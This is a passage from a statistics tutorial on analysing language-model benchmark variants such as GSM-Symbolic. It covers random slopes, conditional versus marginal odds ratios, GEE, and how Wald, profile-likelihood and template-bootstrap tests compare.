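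Clark proposed a test statistic, min-F′, that allowed for chance in the choice of both people and words. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report min-F′ for a time, but many researchers thought it too cautious. Researchers came to usually run two separate tests instead, one averaging over words and one over people, and counted a result if both were significant. This can still produce too many false positives, because neither test allows for both kinds of variation at once.

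Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, showed how to put people and words into one regression, each with its own random effects, and used simulations to compare this method with older tests. Jaeger (2008) argued in *Categorical data analysis* for using logistic mixed models when the outcome is right or wrong. Psychologists had been applying analysis of variance to percentages. That method assumes that the noise is equally large at every accuracy level, but scores near 0% or 100% vary much less than scores near 50%. The method can also predict accuracies above 100%.

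Mixed models then spread to natural language processing. Długosz and colleagues cite papers from 2019 and 2020 that recommended them for evaluations in that field, and by 2026 several evaluations of language models were using the random-intercept form. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested each prompt in several conditions, including with and without web search, and gave every prompt a random intercept because each one appeared many times in the data.

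### Random slopes

With only a random intercept, the model allows some templates to be harder than others but assumes that the variant effect is the same in all of them. That may be wrong, because new numbers could make the arithmetic much harder in one problem and easier in another, for instance one whose original figures were awkward.

Barr and colleagues illustrate differences in intercepts and slopes with an imaginary 28-day cat-food trial. Seven cats take turns, one for each day of the week, and each day's cat eats one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, which gives 56 meals. Some cats eat more than others at every meal, which is a difference in intercepts. Some cats also prefer one recipe, which is a difference in slopes. An ordinary t-test on all the meals gives p = 0.09 in favour of the second recipe. But only seven cats took part, so if their tastes differ, the result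 is weaker evidence of which recipe the next cat will prefer.

A *random slope* gives each template its own variant effect:

log( pₜᵢ / (1 − pₜᵢ) ) = β₀ + uₜ + (β₁ + vₜ)xₜᵢ

β₁ is now the average variant effect, and vₜ is how far template t departs from it. The software estimates the standard deviation of vₜ and its correlation with uₜ. The shorthand is `Correct ~ Variant + (1 + Variant | Template)`.

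Leaving out a random intercept usually makes a within-group comparison less sensitive, whereas leaving out a needed random slope produces false positives. Barr and colleagues call the false-positive rates of intercept-only models potentially "catastrophically high" in such designs. These false positives occur because the values of vₜ in one sample of templates rarely average exactly zero, and an intercept-only model treats the nonzero average as a real effect.

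Suppose researchers had 50 originals and 50 variants for each of 100 templates, with Phi-3.5-mini's accuracies. Suppose also that the variant effect averaged zero across templates but varied between them with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The random-intercept model would give β₁ a standard error of about 0.08. But the choice of templates alone adds chance variation of at least 1/√100 = 0.1, so the true standard error would be 0.13 or more. The test would give a false positive at least 20% of the time instead of 5%. More items from the same templates would shrink the 0.08 but not the 0.1, so the false-positive rate would rise further.

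This may explain a result in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. A paired comparison of per-paper averages found a difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and the language model GPT-5.2 with p = 0.046. A mixed model of the individual review comments gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the change to the greater power of modelling comments directly. However, its equation has a random intercept for each paper but no random slope. If the human reviewer's advantage varied from paper to paper, the paired comparison accounted for that variation but the mixed model did not, so the smaller p-value may partly reflect overconfidence. The study also fitted its model by variational Bayes, a fast approximation that tends to understate uncertainty.

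Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which has every random slope that the design allows. They report that it has good power even when the slopes do not really vary. In reply, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that models with only random intercepts can produce more false positives, but they find that a maximal model can lose a good deal of power when the slopes hardly vary. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a study of eye movements, discusses the same problem and adds that large random-effects structures often fail to converge. In that case, Barr and colleagues would keep the slope and first simplify something else, such as the correlation between intercepts and slopes.

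### One original per template

GSM-Symbolic can't be used to determine whether a random slope is needed. Under Barr and colleagues' rule, a random slope requires more than one observation for each combination of group and condition, but each template has 50 variants and only one original.

Suppose a language model solves 48 of a template's 50 variants and misses the original. The original may be harder for the model than the variants, which would be a difference in slope, or the model may have made the kind of mistake it makes on one variant in 25. A single wrong answer is compatible with both explanations, and rerunning the model with greedy decoding would give the same answer.

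Długosz and colleagues counted the templates where the result on the original and the accuracy on the variants differed by more than 80 points. A difference in slope would be easiest to see in these templates. Depending on the language model, 2 to 10 of the 100 templates had such a gap. But the random-intercept equation also predicts some gaps this large by chance. It predicts about 3 for Phi-3.5-mini, which had 4, and about 7 for Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, which had 10. Both excesses are within the range of chance, but with so few templates, the slopes could still vary a lot without the counts showing it.

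Some researchers add a slope only if it significantly improves the fit. Barr and colleagues warn that this also drops real slopes when there are too few data to detect them, which is a serious risk with one original per template. Długosz and colleagues' model has no slope, but they compute p-values by repeatedly sampling whole templates, so the uncertainty still reflects differences between templates.

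A better design would have several observations on both sides of the comparison. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on decisions in mass-casualty emergencies, put every question to every language model nine times, using three prompts and three versions of the syntax, so its mixed model could include a random slope for each language model within each question. For GSM-Symbolic, researchers could ask each original many times with random sampling of the output, which would separate occasional errors from consistent ones. They could also write several rewordings of each original that keep its names and numbers. Both options need few resources, but a reworded question is no longer the exact text that a model may have memorised.

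Writing more templates would be more useful, and GSM8K has plenty of unused problems to base them on. With 500 templates and 10 variants of each, the total would still be 5,000 variants, but from five times as many originals. By the paired calculation, the standard error of Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy difference would fall from 2.45 points to about 1.1. However, people would have to turn 400 more problems into templates and check them.

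### Conditional logistic regression

*Conditional logistic regression* removes the template difficulties from the calculation altogether. It takes the number of correct answers in each template as given and considers only whether the original is one of them. If a language model gets k of a template's 51 items right, the probability that the original is among the k is

k / ( k + (51 − k) × e^β₁ )

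The difficulty uₜ cancels out, so there is no integral to approximate and no need to assume that difficulties are normally distributed. If there is no variant effect, e^β₁ is 1 and the probability is k/51, as it would be if the correct answers were assigned at random. For a template with 41 correct answers, the probability is 80% with no variant effect and 93% with an odds ratio of 0.33.

If there is no variant effect, adding up k/51 over Phi-3.5-mini's 100 templates gives an expected 79.6 correct originals. The model got 87 right, about three standard errors more. With one variant per template, the method uses only the pairs in which the model got exactly one of the two questions right, as McNemar's test does. In the invented example with a 10–4 split, the estimated odds ratio is 4/10 = 0.4.

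Whatever the value of β₁, the formula gives a probability of 1 if k is 51 and 0 if k is 0, so templates that a language model answers all right or all wrong don't affect the estimate of β₁. According to Długosz and colleagues' counts, this would exclude 10% of the templates for Gemma-7b, 33% for Phi-3.5-mini and 56% for Gemma-2-27b-it, leaving 44 templates for the last model.

The loss is small, because such templates also contribute very little to the mixed model's estimate of β₁. On the easy template in the table above, the chance of a correct answer was 99.9% for the original and 99.6% for each variant, so an all-correct result is likely with or without a variant effect. The mixed model mostly uses these templates to estimate σ. However, conditional logistic regression can't estimate accuracy, difficulty or the effect of anything that is constant within a template, such as its topic. It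 also assumes that all templates share the same β₁, so it doesn't solve the problem of random slopes.

For these reasons it works best as a check on the mixed model. If the two odds ratios are close, the result probably doesn't depend much on the assumption that difficulties are normally distributed.

### NIST's comparison with plain averaging

Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler methods on the easier task of estimating each language model's accuracy. They used simulated data and results from their own tests of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

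They tried three methods. The simple average is the mean score over the questions, with the usual standard error. The "regression-free" method also uses averages, but it takes several trials per question and separates the variation between questions from the variation between trials. The third method, a mixed model, also estimates a capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question.

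On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The mixed model had the narrowest confidence intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the simple average, whose intervals were still valid. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much wider than necessary because they included uncertainty from sampling questions, even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

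The mixed model's extra precision comes partly from extra assumptions. NIST reports the advantage for mixed models that are "well specified", meaning that the equation has the right terms and its distributions roughly match the data. The experiments also concern a language model's accuracy on one set of questions. Researchers shouldn't expect the same gain for a variant effect, because each template has only one original, which limits the precision.

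Mixed models can also separate how consistently language models answer the same question from how much questions vary in difficulty. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. For GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

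NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions. For GSM-Symbolic, one check is to calculate how many templates a language model should get entirely right or entirely wrong under the random-intercept equation, and compare that with Długosz and colleagues' counts. The expected numbers below are calculated from their accuracies, odds ratios and values of σ.

| Language model | σ | Templates all right or all wrong, expected | Counted |
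|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 2.55 | 11 | 10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.91 | 30 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 4.17 | 58 | 56 |

The agreement is good for all three. Some agreement is expected because the software estimated σ from the same answers, but a badly wrong distribution of difficulties would probably have put too many or too few templates at the extremes. This check tests only the random intercepts and gives almost no evidence about whether the variant effect is the same in every template.

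## Reading an odds ratio

A mixed model gives the variant effect as β₁, a change in log-odds, which is hard to picture. Raising e to the power β₁ turns it into an *odds ratio*, the odds of a correct answer on variants divided by the odds on originals. Długosz and colleagues report β₁ = −0.316 for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The odds ratio is e^−0.316 ≈ 0.73, so within any one template the odds of a correct answer on a variant are 73% of the odds on the original. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no variant effect, and one above 1 would mean variants are easier.

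### What an odds ratio means in percentage points

To convert an odds ratio, turn the baseline accuracy into odds, multiply by the odds ratio, and turn the result back into an accuracy. At a baseline of 80% the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves them to 2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 66.7%. In one step, with p for the baseline and r for the odds ratio,

new accuracy = r × p / (1 − p + r × p)

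The same odds ratio of 0.5 gives very different drops at different baselines:

| Accuracy on originals | Odds | Halved odds | Accuracy on variants | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.056 | 5.3% | 4.7 |

The largest drop that an odds ratio of 0.5 can produce is 17.2 points, from 58.6% to 41.4%.

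An odds ratio of 0.5 means roughly "half as likely to be correct" only in the bottom row, though people often read it that way at any baseline. At a baseline of 95%, accuracy falls only to 90.5%, but the errors nearly double, from 5 to 9.5 per hundred. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of when language models act in ways that people would disapprove of, describes an odds ratio of 2 as "loosely" a doubling of the rate. That is close for its examples of 1% rising to 2% and 5% rising to 10%. Its example of 33% rising to 50% also has an odds ratio of about 2, but the rate grows by only half.

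### Conditional and marginal odds ratios

In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, Phi-2 answered 60.0% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants correctly. Its odds of a correct answer fell from 1.50 to 0.66, which is an odds ratio of 0.44. Their mixed model gives an odds ratio of 0.23 for the same answers. Both figures are correct, because 0.44 is the *marginal* odds ratio, which compares the overall accuracies, while 0.23 is the *conditional* odds ratio, which compares an original with a variant of the same template.

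An example with two levels of difficulty shows how they can differ. It is adapted from a medical example in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), with the direction of the effect reversed and templates in place of patients. Half of the templates are easy for the language model and half are harder, and the conditional odds ratio is 0.2 in both halves.

| Templates | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Drop (points) |
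|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder half | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0.20 | 33.3 |
| Easy half | 98.0% | 90.9% | 0.20 | 7.1 |
| All | 90.7% | 70.5% | 0.24 | 20.2 |

The overall drop is the average of the two drops, but the overall odds ratio is closer to 1 than the odds ratio in either half. For this reason, statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible* and the difference in percentage points collapsible.

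The geometry in *Rothman diagrams* (2023) makes this easier to see. Each template can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its accuracy on originals and its accuracy on variants. Templates with no variant effect lie on the diagonal. Templates with an odds ratio of 0.2 lie on a curve that bows away from the diagonal, so the average of several different points on it falls between the curve and the diagonal, where the odds ratio is closer to 1. Templates with the same drop in percentage points lie on a straight line, so their average stays on the line. The shift toward 1 can be large: in one of the paper's examples, two age groups each have an odds ratio of 1.54, but a population split almost evenly between them has an odds ratio of 1.23.

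The odds ratio changes from 0.44 to 0.23 because the mixed model accounts for differences in template difficulty, not because it removes a bias. Epidemiologists often look for confounding by checking whether an estimate moves when they adjust for another variable, but that check would mislead here. Template difficulty could confound the comparison only if the originals came from easier templates than the variants did. In GSM-Symbolic every template supplies one original and 50 variants, so the mix of difficulties is the same for both. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the odds ratio changes in the same way even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, whenever researchers add a variable that predicts the outcome. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, calls this well established.

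### Converting one into the other

Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) found a simple approximation, which Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) restate in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*:

marginal log odds ratio ≈ conditional log odds ratio / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the random intercepts, which is 6.14 for Phi-2. The calculation has three steps:

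1. The conditional log odds ratio is ln 0.23 ≈ −1.47.
2. The divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 6.14) = √3.12 ≈ 1.77.
3. The marginal log odds ratio is −1.47/1.77 ≈ −0.83, and e^−0.83 ≈ 0.44.

This matches the odds ratio from the overall accuracies. For Phi-3.5-mini, the same calculation converts the conditional odds ratio of 0.33 to 0.57, and the overall accuracies give 0.58.

The number 0.346 comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is almost the same as the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.7. A language model's answer to an item depends on two roughly normal quantities: the chance element in the answer, with variance 1.7² = 2.89, and the template's difficulty, with variance σ². Only the first varies within one template, but both vary across templates, so the standard deviation rises from 1.7 to √(2.89 + σ²) and the same shift in log-odds moves fewer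 answers from right to wrong. The ratio of the two standard deviations is √(1 + σ²/2.89), and 1/2.89 = 0.346. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* uses the formula with σ²/2.89.

Applying a conditional odds ratio to an average rate can give badly wrong predictions. Applying Phi-2's conditional odds ratio of 0.23 to its 60% accuracy on originals predicts 26% accuracy on variants, but its actual accuracy was 39.7%. The same mistake is easy to make with Martorell, Brau and colleagues' *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how often language models refuse requests that would shift power between people. The 24 models refused 3.1% of requests for help in gaining power at nobody's expense, and 14.5% of requests to take power from someone else without gaining any. These rates give an odds ratio of about 5.3, but the reported odds ratio is 12.7 because it comes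 from a mixed model with random effects for prompts and language models. Applying 12.7 to the 3.1% predicts a refusal rate of 29%, twice the actual 14.5%.

### Why odds ratios from different language models don't rank them

Each language model has its own fit and therefore its own σ². The marginal odds ratios below are calculated from the accuracies, and the other figures come from Długosz and colleagues.

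| Language model | Originals | Variants | Difference (points) | σ² | Conditional odds ratio | Marginal odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 90.0% | 87.60% | −2.4 | 17.4 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 52.0% | 45.32% | −6.7 | 7.0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.44% | −7.6 | 11.3 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.78% | −8.2 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

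Gemma-2-27b-it has a slightly larger variant effect than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 by conditional odds ratio, but it loses only about a third as many percentage points. Most of that gap comes from the difference in baseline accuracy. If Gemma-2-27b-it had a baseline accuracy of 52% and the same marginal odds ratio of 0.78, it would have lost about 6 points, nearly as many as Mistral did.

The order of the odds ratios reverses because the models' template variances differ. Some templates are very easy for Gemma-2-27b-it and others very hard, with few in between, so its σ² is large and its conditional odds ratio is much further from 1 than its marginal one. With a σ² of 17.4, Mistral's marginal effect would correspond to a conditional odds ratio of about 0.48 instead of 0.60. The last two rows show the same effect with a smaller difference in accuracy. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7b-it have almost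 equal conditional odds ratios, but their marginal ones are 0.74 and 0.66.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where researchers combine odds ratios from trials with different mixes of patients. The more the patients' baseline risks vary, the more the odds ratio for the whole group shrinks towards 1, so two trials of an equally effective drug can report different odds ratios. (Chance matters too. The intervals around 0.58 and 0.60 are far wider than the gap between them.)

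Putting all the language models into one regression gives every effect a common scale, so researchers can express one effect in terms of another. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, which translates the GSM-Symbolic templates into 15 languages. Their regression has random effects for templates, languages and language models, among others. They estimate that a language model with 32 billion parameters does as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

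But their regression uses a single template variance for all the language models. The separate fits by Długosz and colleagues gave variances from 5.0 to 17.4, so a common value would be a strong assumption for their 20 models.

### An average effect in percentage points

The same fit can also give the variant effect in percentage points. The calculation goes through the templates:

1. Take a difficulty u from the normal distribution with variance σ².
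2. Calculate the chance of a correct answer on an original, from β₀ + u, and on a variant, from β₀ + β₁ + u.
3. Repeat for many values of u, average the two columns of probabilities, and subtract.

For Phi-2, an intercept β₀ of about 0.7 roughly reproduces the overall accuracies. Three of the many templates in the average look like this:

| Template | Original | Each variant | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
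| Hard (one standard deviation below typical) | 14% | 4% | 11 |
| Typical | 67% | 32% | 35 |
| Easy (one standard deviation above typical) | 96% | 85% | 11 |

Averaged over the whole distribution, accuracy falls from 59% to 40%, a drop of about 19 points. The raw accuracies gave 20.3.

A common shortcut is to calculate the drop for only the typical template, by setting u to zero. This would give a drop of 35 points for Phi-2, nearly twice the real one, and 4 points for Phi-3.5-mini, whose real drop was 7.6. The error also appears with the published coefficients for Gemma-2-2b. Its β₀ of −2.358 gives an 8.6% chance of solving a typical original, but the model solved 24.0% of all the originals. Averaging over templates gives 23%.

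Pavlou and colleagues tested the shortcut on simulated patients from different hospitals. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 for well-calibrated predictions and lower when predictions are too extreme. At an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the slope was 0.79 for the shortcut and 0.98 for the full average. The intraclass correlations in the GSM-Symbolic rerun are at least 0.6, so the shortcut's predictions should be even less well calibrated there.

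The average also depends on which templates it covers. Drawing u from the fitted distribution estimates the drop in what NIST calls generalized accuracy, while using the fitted difficulties of the 100 actual templates estimates the drop in what it calls benchmark accuracy.

In a balanced design like GSM-Symbolic's, the raw accuracy difference already estimates the average effect, so the calculation is mainly useful for checking the fit. It becomes necessary when some templates have more variants than others, or when the regression includes other predictors, such as the size of the numbers in a question.

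### Generalized estimating equations

*Generalized estimating equations* (GEE) estimate the marginal odds ratio directly. They fit a logistic regression without random effects and account for the correlation within templates separately. The researcher guesses how answers from the same template are related, which is called the "working" correlation. The software computes clustered standard errors, much like Miller's, that don't require this guess to be right.

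The simplest guess is that answers are independent. The coefficients are then the same as in a plain logistic regression, so Phi-2's odds ratio would be exactly the 0.44 from the overall accuracies. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a test of language models on data-analysis code, assumed independence for its 87,552 answers to 304 questions. An alternative there, which gave every pair of answers to a question the same correlation, did not converge. For GSM-Symbolic, both assumptions would give the same odds ratio, because every template has the same number of originals and variants.

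GEE suits questions about a whole population. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) asked clinicians to judge whether descriptions of patients were written by AI, and used GEE to estimate the average effect across clinicians. The odds of an AI verdict were 0.05 times as high for descriptions from the paper's full method as for those from a plain prompt. The intraclass correlation was only about 0.08, so by the approximation above, the log odds ratio from a mixed model would differ from the GEE estimate by about 5%, compared with 77% for Phi-2.

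For benchmark variants, GEE is the better choice for measuring how far overall accuracy falls, or for estimating odds ratios that don't depend on each language model's σ². It also doesn't require template difficulties to be normally distributed. Researchers can use GEE to estimate a difference in percentage points instead of an odds ratio, as *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* does for paired medical data.

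A mixed model is better for asking how rewriting affects a given problem and for estimating how much templates differ. Pavlou and colleagues also prefer it when data are missing for reasons related to the groups, for instance if a language model ran out of space mainly on hard templates. Benchmark researchers can avoid the missing data by marking such answers wrong, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did with any response without a readable answer.

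### Log-odds or percentage points

The main argument for log-odds is that accuracy is bounded at 0% and 100%, so a change of a few points matters more near those limits than in the middle. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a change from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a much bigger relative change. Gemma-2b and Llama-3-8B each lost 7 to 8 points on GSM-Symbolic's variants. Gemma-2b fell from 19.0% to 12.0%, losing more than a third of its correct answers, while Llama-3-8B lost about one in seven. The marginal odds ratio is therefore further from 1 for Gemma-2b (0.58) than for Llama-3-8B (0.74).

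A language model that solves only 10% of the originals can't lose 20 points as Phi-2 did, so ranking by percentage points tends to make the weakest models look robust. Conversely, a model near 100% has little room to do better on variants. Martorell and colleagues chose odds ratios for a similar reason. Their models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, and they wanted to compare conditions independently of the overall refusal rate. A marginal odds ratio does this reasonably well, but a conditional one still depends on how much the prompts or templates vary.

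Percentage points describe the consequences better than odds ratios do. On 1,000 new questions like the variants, Gemma-2-27b-it would make about 24 more mistakes than on 1,000 like the originals, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would make about 67 more. Their conditional odds ratios, 0.58 and 0.60, are nearly the same, so they wouldn't help someone choose between the models. Differences in percentage points can also be averaged over templates without distortion, and they mean the same thing whichever statistical method produced them.

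Researchers can report both, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* does for ChatGPT with and without web search. They need to label each odds ratio as conditional or marginal, and to give the template variance beside a conditional one. For Phi-2, the full entry would be an accuracy of 60.0% on originals and 39.7% on variants, a difference of −20.3 points, and a conditional odds ratio of 0.23 with a template variance of 6.14.

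## Confidence intervals and p-values for the odds ratio

Phi-2's odds ratio of 0.23 is an estimate from 100 templates, and another 100 would give a different figure. It needs a confidence interval, and a p-value for the null hypothesis that the true odds ratio is 1. The method can decide whether a result counts as significant. In the first version of their paper, Długosz and colleagues used Wald tests and found a significant variant effect in 10 of 20 language models. They switched to resampling templates after reviewers asked for more checks, and found a significant effect in 8 models, although the accuracies were the same in both versions.

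### Wald intervals

A Wald interval needs only the estimate and its standard error, both in log-odds. For Phi-3.5-mini, the first version gave an odds ratio of 0.33 and a standard error of 0.41. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the odds ratio, ln 0.33 ≈ −1.11.
2. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, −1.11 ± 1.96 × 0.41, which gives −1.91 to −0.31.
3. Raise e to the power of each limit, which gives odds ratios from 0.15 to 0.74.

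The interval is symmetric in log-odds but not in odds ratios, where the upper limit is 2.2 times the estimate and the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.2. The p-value is calculated by dividing the log-odds estimate by its standard error, which here gives −1.11/0.41 ≈ −2.7. A standard normal distribution gives a value at least that far from zero 0.7% of the time, so p ≈ 0.007.

The standard error comes from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, as lme4's *Compute Confidence Intervals for Parameters* explains. If the likelihood falls steeply on both sides of the best β₁, nearby values fit the data much worse and the standard error is small. The Wald method assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood is a parabola with that curvature at every distance from the peak.

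### Profile likelihood and the likelihood-ratio test

A *profile likelihood* interval uses the actual log-likelihood curve instead. The software fixes β₁ at many values in turn, refits β₀ and σ each time, and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every value of β₁ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. lme4 computes intervals this way by default.

The matching test is the *likelihood-ratio test*. It fits the model once with β₁ free and once with β₁ = 0, then doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the variant has no effect and the sample is large, the result exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. The 1.92 used for the interval is half of 3.84.

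The two methods are easiest to compare on paired data, as in McNemar's test. Suppose researchers pair each original with one variant, and on 20 templates the language model gets exactly one of the two right. The estimated odds ratio is the number of pairs with only the variant right divided by the number with only the original right. The Wald standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of these two counts. The figures below are all calculated.

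| Only original right – only variant right | Odds ratio | Wald interval | Profile interval | Wald p | Likelihood-ratio p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–4 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.68 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 18–2 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.48 | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 19–1 | 0.05 | 0.007 to 0.39 | 0.003 to 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| 20–0 | 0 | none | 0 to 0.10 | none | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 |

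The Wald p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.004 when the split goes from 18–2 to 19–1, even though the evidence is stronger. The estimate moves further from zero, but its standard error grows faster. Statisticians call this the Hauck-Donner effect. McMaster University's *notes for week 5* give large estimates as its hallmark. A very strong effect can therefore have a large Wald p-value.

The 20–0 split is an example of *separation*. No finite odds ratio fits best, because the likelihood keeps rising as β₁ goes to minus infinity. Software usually stops at a large negative estimate with a very large standard error, so the Wald p-value is close to 1. The same thing happens in the full mixed model if a language model answers all 100 originals correctly and misses some variants. The software may not give a warning. The troubleshooting guide for glmmTMB, another R package for mixed models, shows a fit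 that finishes without a warning even though one estimated probability is about 0.00000004.

Profile intervals still work under separation because they can be unbounded at one end. But the likelihood-ratio p-values in the table are several times smaller than the exact ones, because 20 pairs are too few for the 3.84 rule to be accurate. Profiling a mixed model also takes many refits, any of which can fail. Lecture notes on *generalized linear mixed models* call profile intervals "expensive/fragile" and Wald tests "sometimes awful". A profile uses the same equation as the Wald test, so neither accounts for a needed random slope that the equation omits.

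### The template bootstrap

A *template bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Długosz and colleagues repeated it 2,000 times for each combination of language model and prompt format:

1. Draw 100 templates at random from the 100, with replacement. On average, a resample has about 63 different templates, some of them two or more times.
2. Copy all 51 rows of each template drawn, and give every copy a new template label.
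3. Fit the mixed model to the resampled rows and save β₁.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 2,000 fits, and keep a record of every fit that fails or produces a warning. Discard those fits or keep them, by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Sort the saved values of β₁, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and raise e to the power of each to get the interval for the odds ratio.
6. Find the share of the saved values below zero and the share above it. The p-value is twice the smaller share.

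Drawing whole templates keeps correlated answers together. Drawing single rows would break up the templates and leave out about 37 of the 100 originals each time. The new labels in step 2 stop the software from merging two copies of a template into one with 102 rows and a single random intercept. Without them, the refit would have about 63 templates instead of 100 and would no longer repeat the original analysis.

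The method doesn't assume that β₁ has a normal distribution, so the interval can be lopsided. It also doesn't need a standard error from the curvature of the likelihood.

The p-value in step 6 is less reliable than the interval. A p-value should be calculated assuming no variant effect, but the resamples come from the observed data, which may contain one. Doubling the smaller tail works if the estimates would scatter around zero in the same way as they do around the observed value. R-universe's *Inference Where Standard Mixed-Model p-values Break Down* describes software that does not calculate a p-value from resampled clusters for this reason.

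A *parametric bootstrap* simulates the null hypothesis. Researchers fit the model without a variant effect, generate artificial answers from it, and fit the models with and without the effect to those answers. Repeating this many times shows how large the likelihood-ratio statistic gets by chance. This avoids the 3.84 rule, but the artificial answers are only as realistic as the fitted model that generated them. The bootstrap option in lme4's interval function is also parametric, so researchers who want to resample templates have to write their own loop.

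Both the template bootstrap and the mixed model work poorly when a language model misses very few originals. If it misses one, about 37% of resamples leave out that template and so have separation. If it misses five, as GPT-4o did, 0.6% of resamples leave out all five templates. Having few templates causes other problems for the bootstrap even without separation.

### From ten significant models to eight

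On the original prompt format, the two language models whose results lost significance were Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gemma-2-2b's Wald result was a numerical failure. The first version gave its odds ratio as 0.73 with an interval from 0.73 to 0.73, and its coefficient of −0.316 was 711 standard errors from zero. That implies a standard error of about 0.0004, while the other 19 models had standard errors between 0.27 and 0.48. With a more typical standard error of 0.33, the coefficient would be about one standard error from zero and the p-value about 0.34. The coefficient is reasonable for a drop in accuracy from 24.0% to 20.9%. Gemma-2-2b's result was one of only two in the first version that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

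The fit for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was unremarkable, with a Wald interval for the odds ratio from 0.26 to 0.92 and a p-value of 0.027. However, the variant effect was not significant with the bootstrap.

Długosz and colleagues compared the Wald and bootstrap methods on 132 tests. These appear to be 20 tests on the original prompt format, 32 for eight language models on four other formats, and 80 from a second regression that adds the size of the numbers in each question. The methods disagreed in 14 tests. Only the Wald result was significant in 11 of these, and only the bootstrap result was significant in the other 3. Failed convergence was linked to 5 of the 11, and the other 6 need a different explanation.

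Three of the disagreements are from one of the other formats, which asks the model to write a short Python function:

| Language model | Odds ratio | Wald p | Bootstrap p | Bootstrap interval | Fits without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.51 | 0.093 | 0.0495 | 0.23 to 1.00 | 1,898 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.97 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 1.00 to 3.99 | 2,000 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.066 | 0.24 to 1.04 | 1,926 |

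Two of these significance results depend on a single resample. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value implies that 47 of its 1,898 estimates were on the far side of zero, because 2 × 47/1,898 = 0.0495. With 48, the p-value would have been 0.0506. Llama-3-8B had 50 of 2,000, which gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, not below the threshold. With 49, it would have been significant.

Another 2,000 random resamples could easily reverse both results, because a p-value near 0.05 computed from 2,000 resamples has a standard error of about 0.007 from the random draws alone. Using 20,000 resamples would cut this to about 0.002. More resamples would also help with very small p-values, since the smallest nonzero value 2,000 resamples can produce is 0.001.

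The methods can disagree without either being badly wrong. Gemma-7b-it's p-values of 0.032 and 0.066 are similar amounts of evidence, though they fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold. For Gemma-2-2b, however, the Wald result was nonsense.

### What lme4's gradient warnings mean

lme4 finds the best-fitting values by moving through possible values of the parameters and keeping those that raise the likelihood. At the top of the hill the slope, or gradient, should be zero in every direction. After the search, lme4 estimates the gradient and prints a warning if it is too far from zero. According to the change log of lme4, the threshold for logistic mixed models has been 0.002 since 2020.

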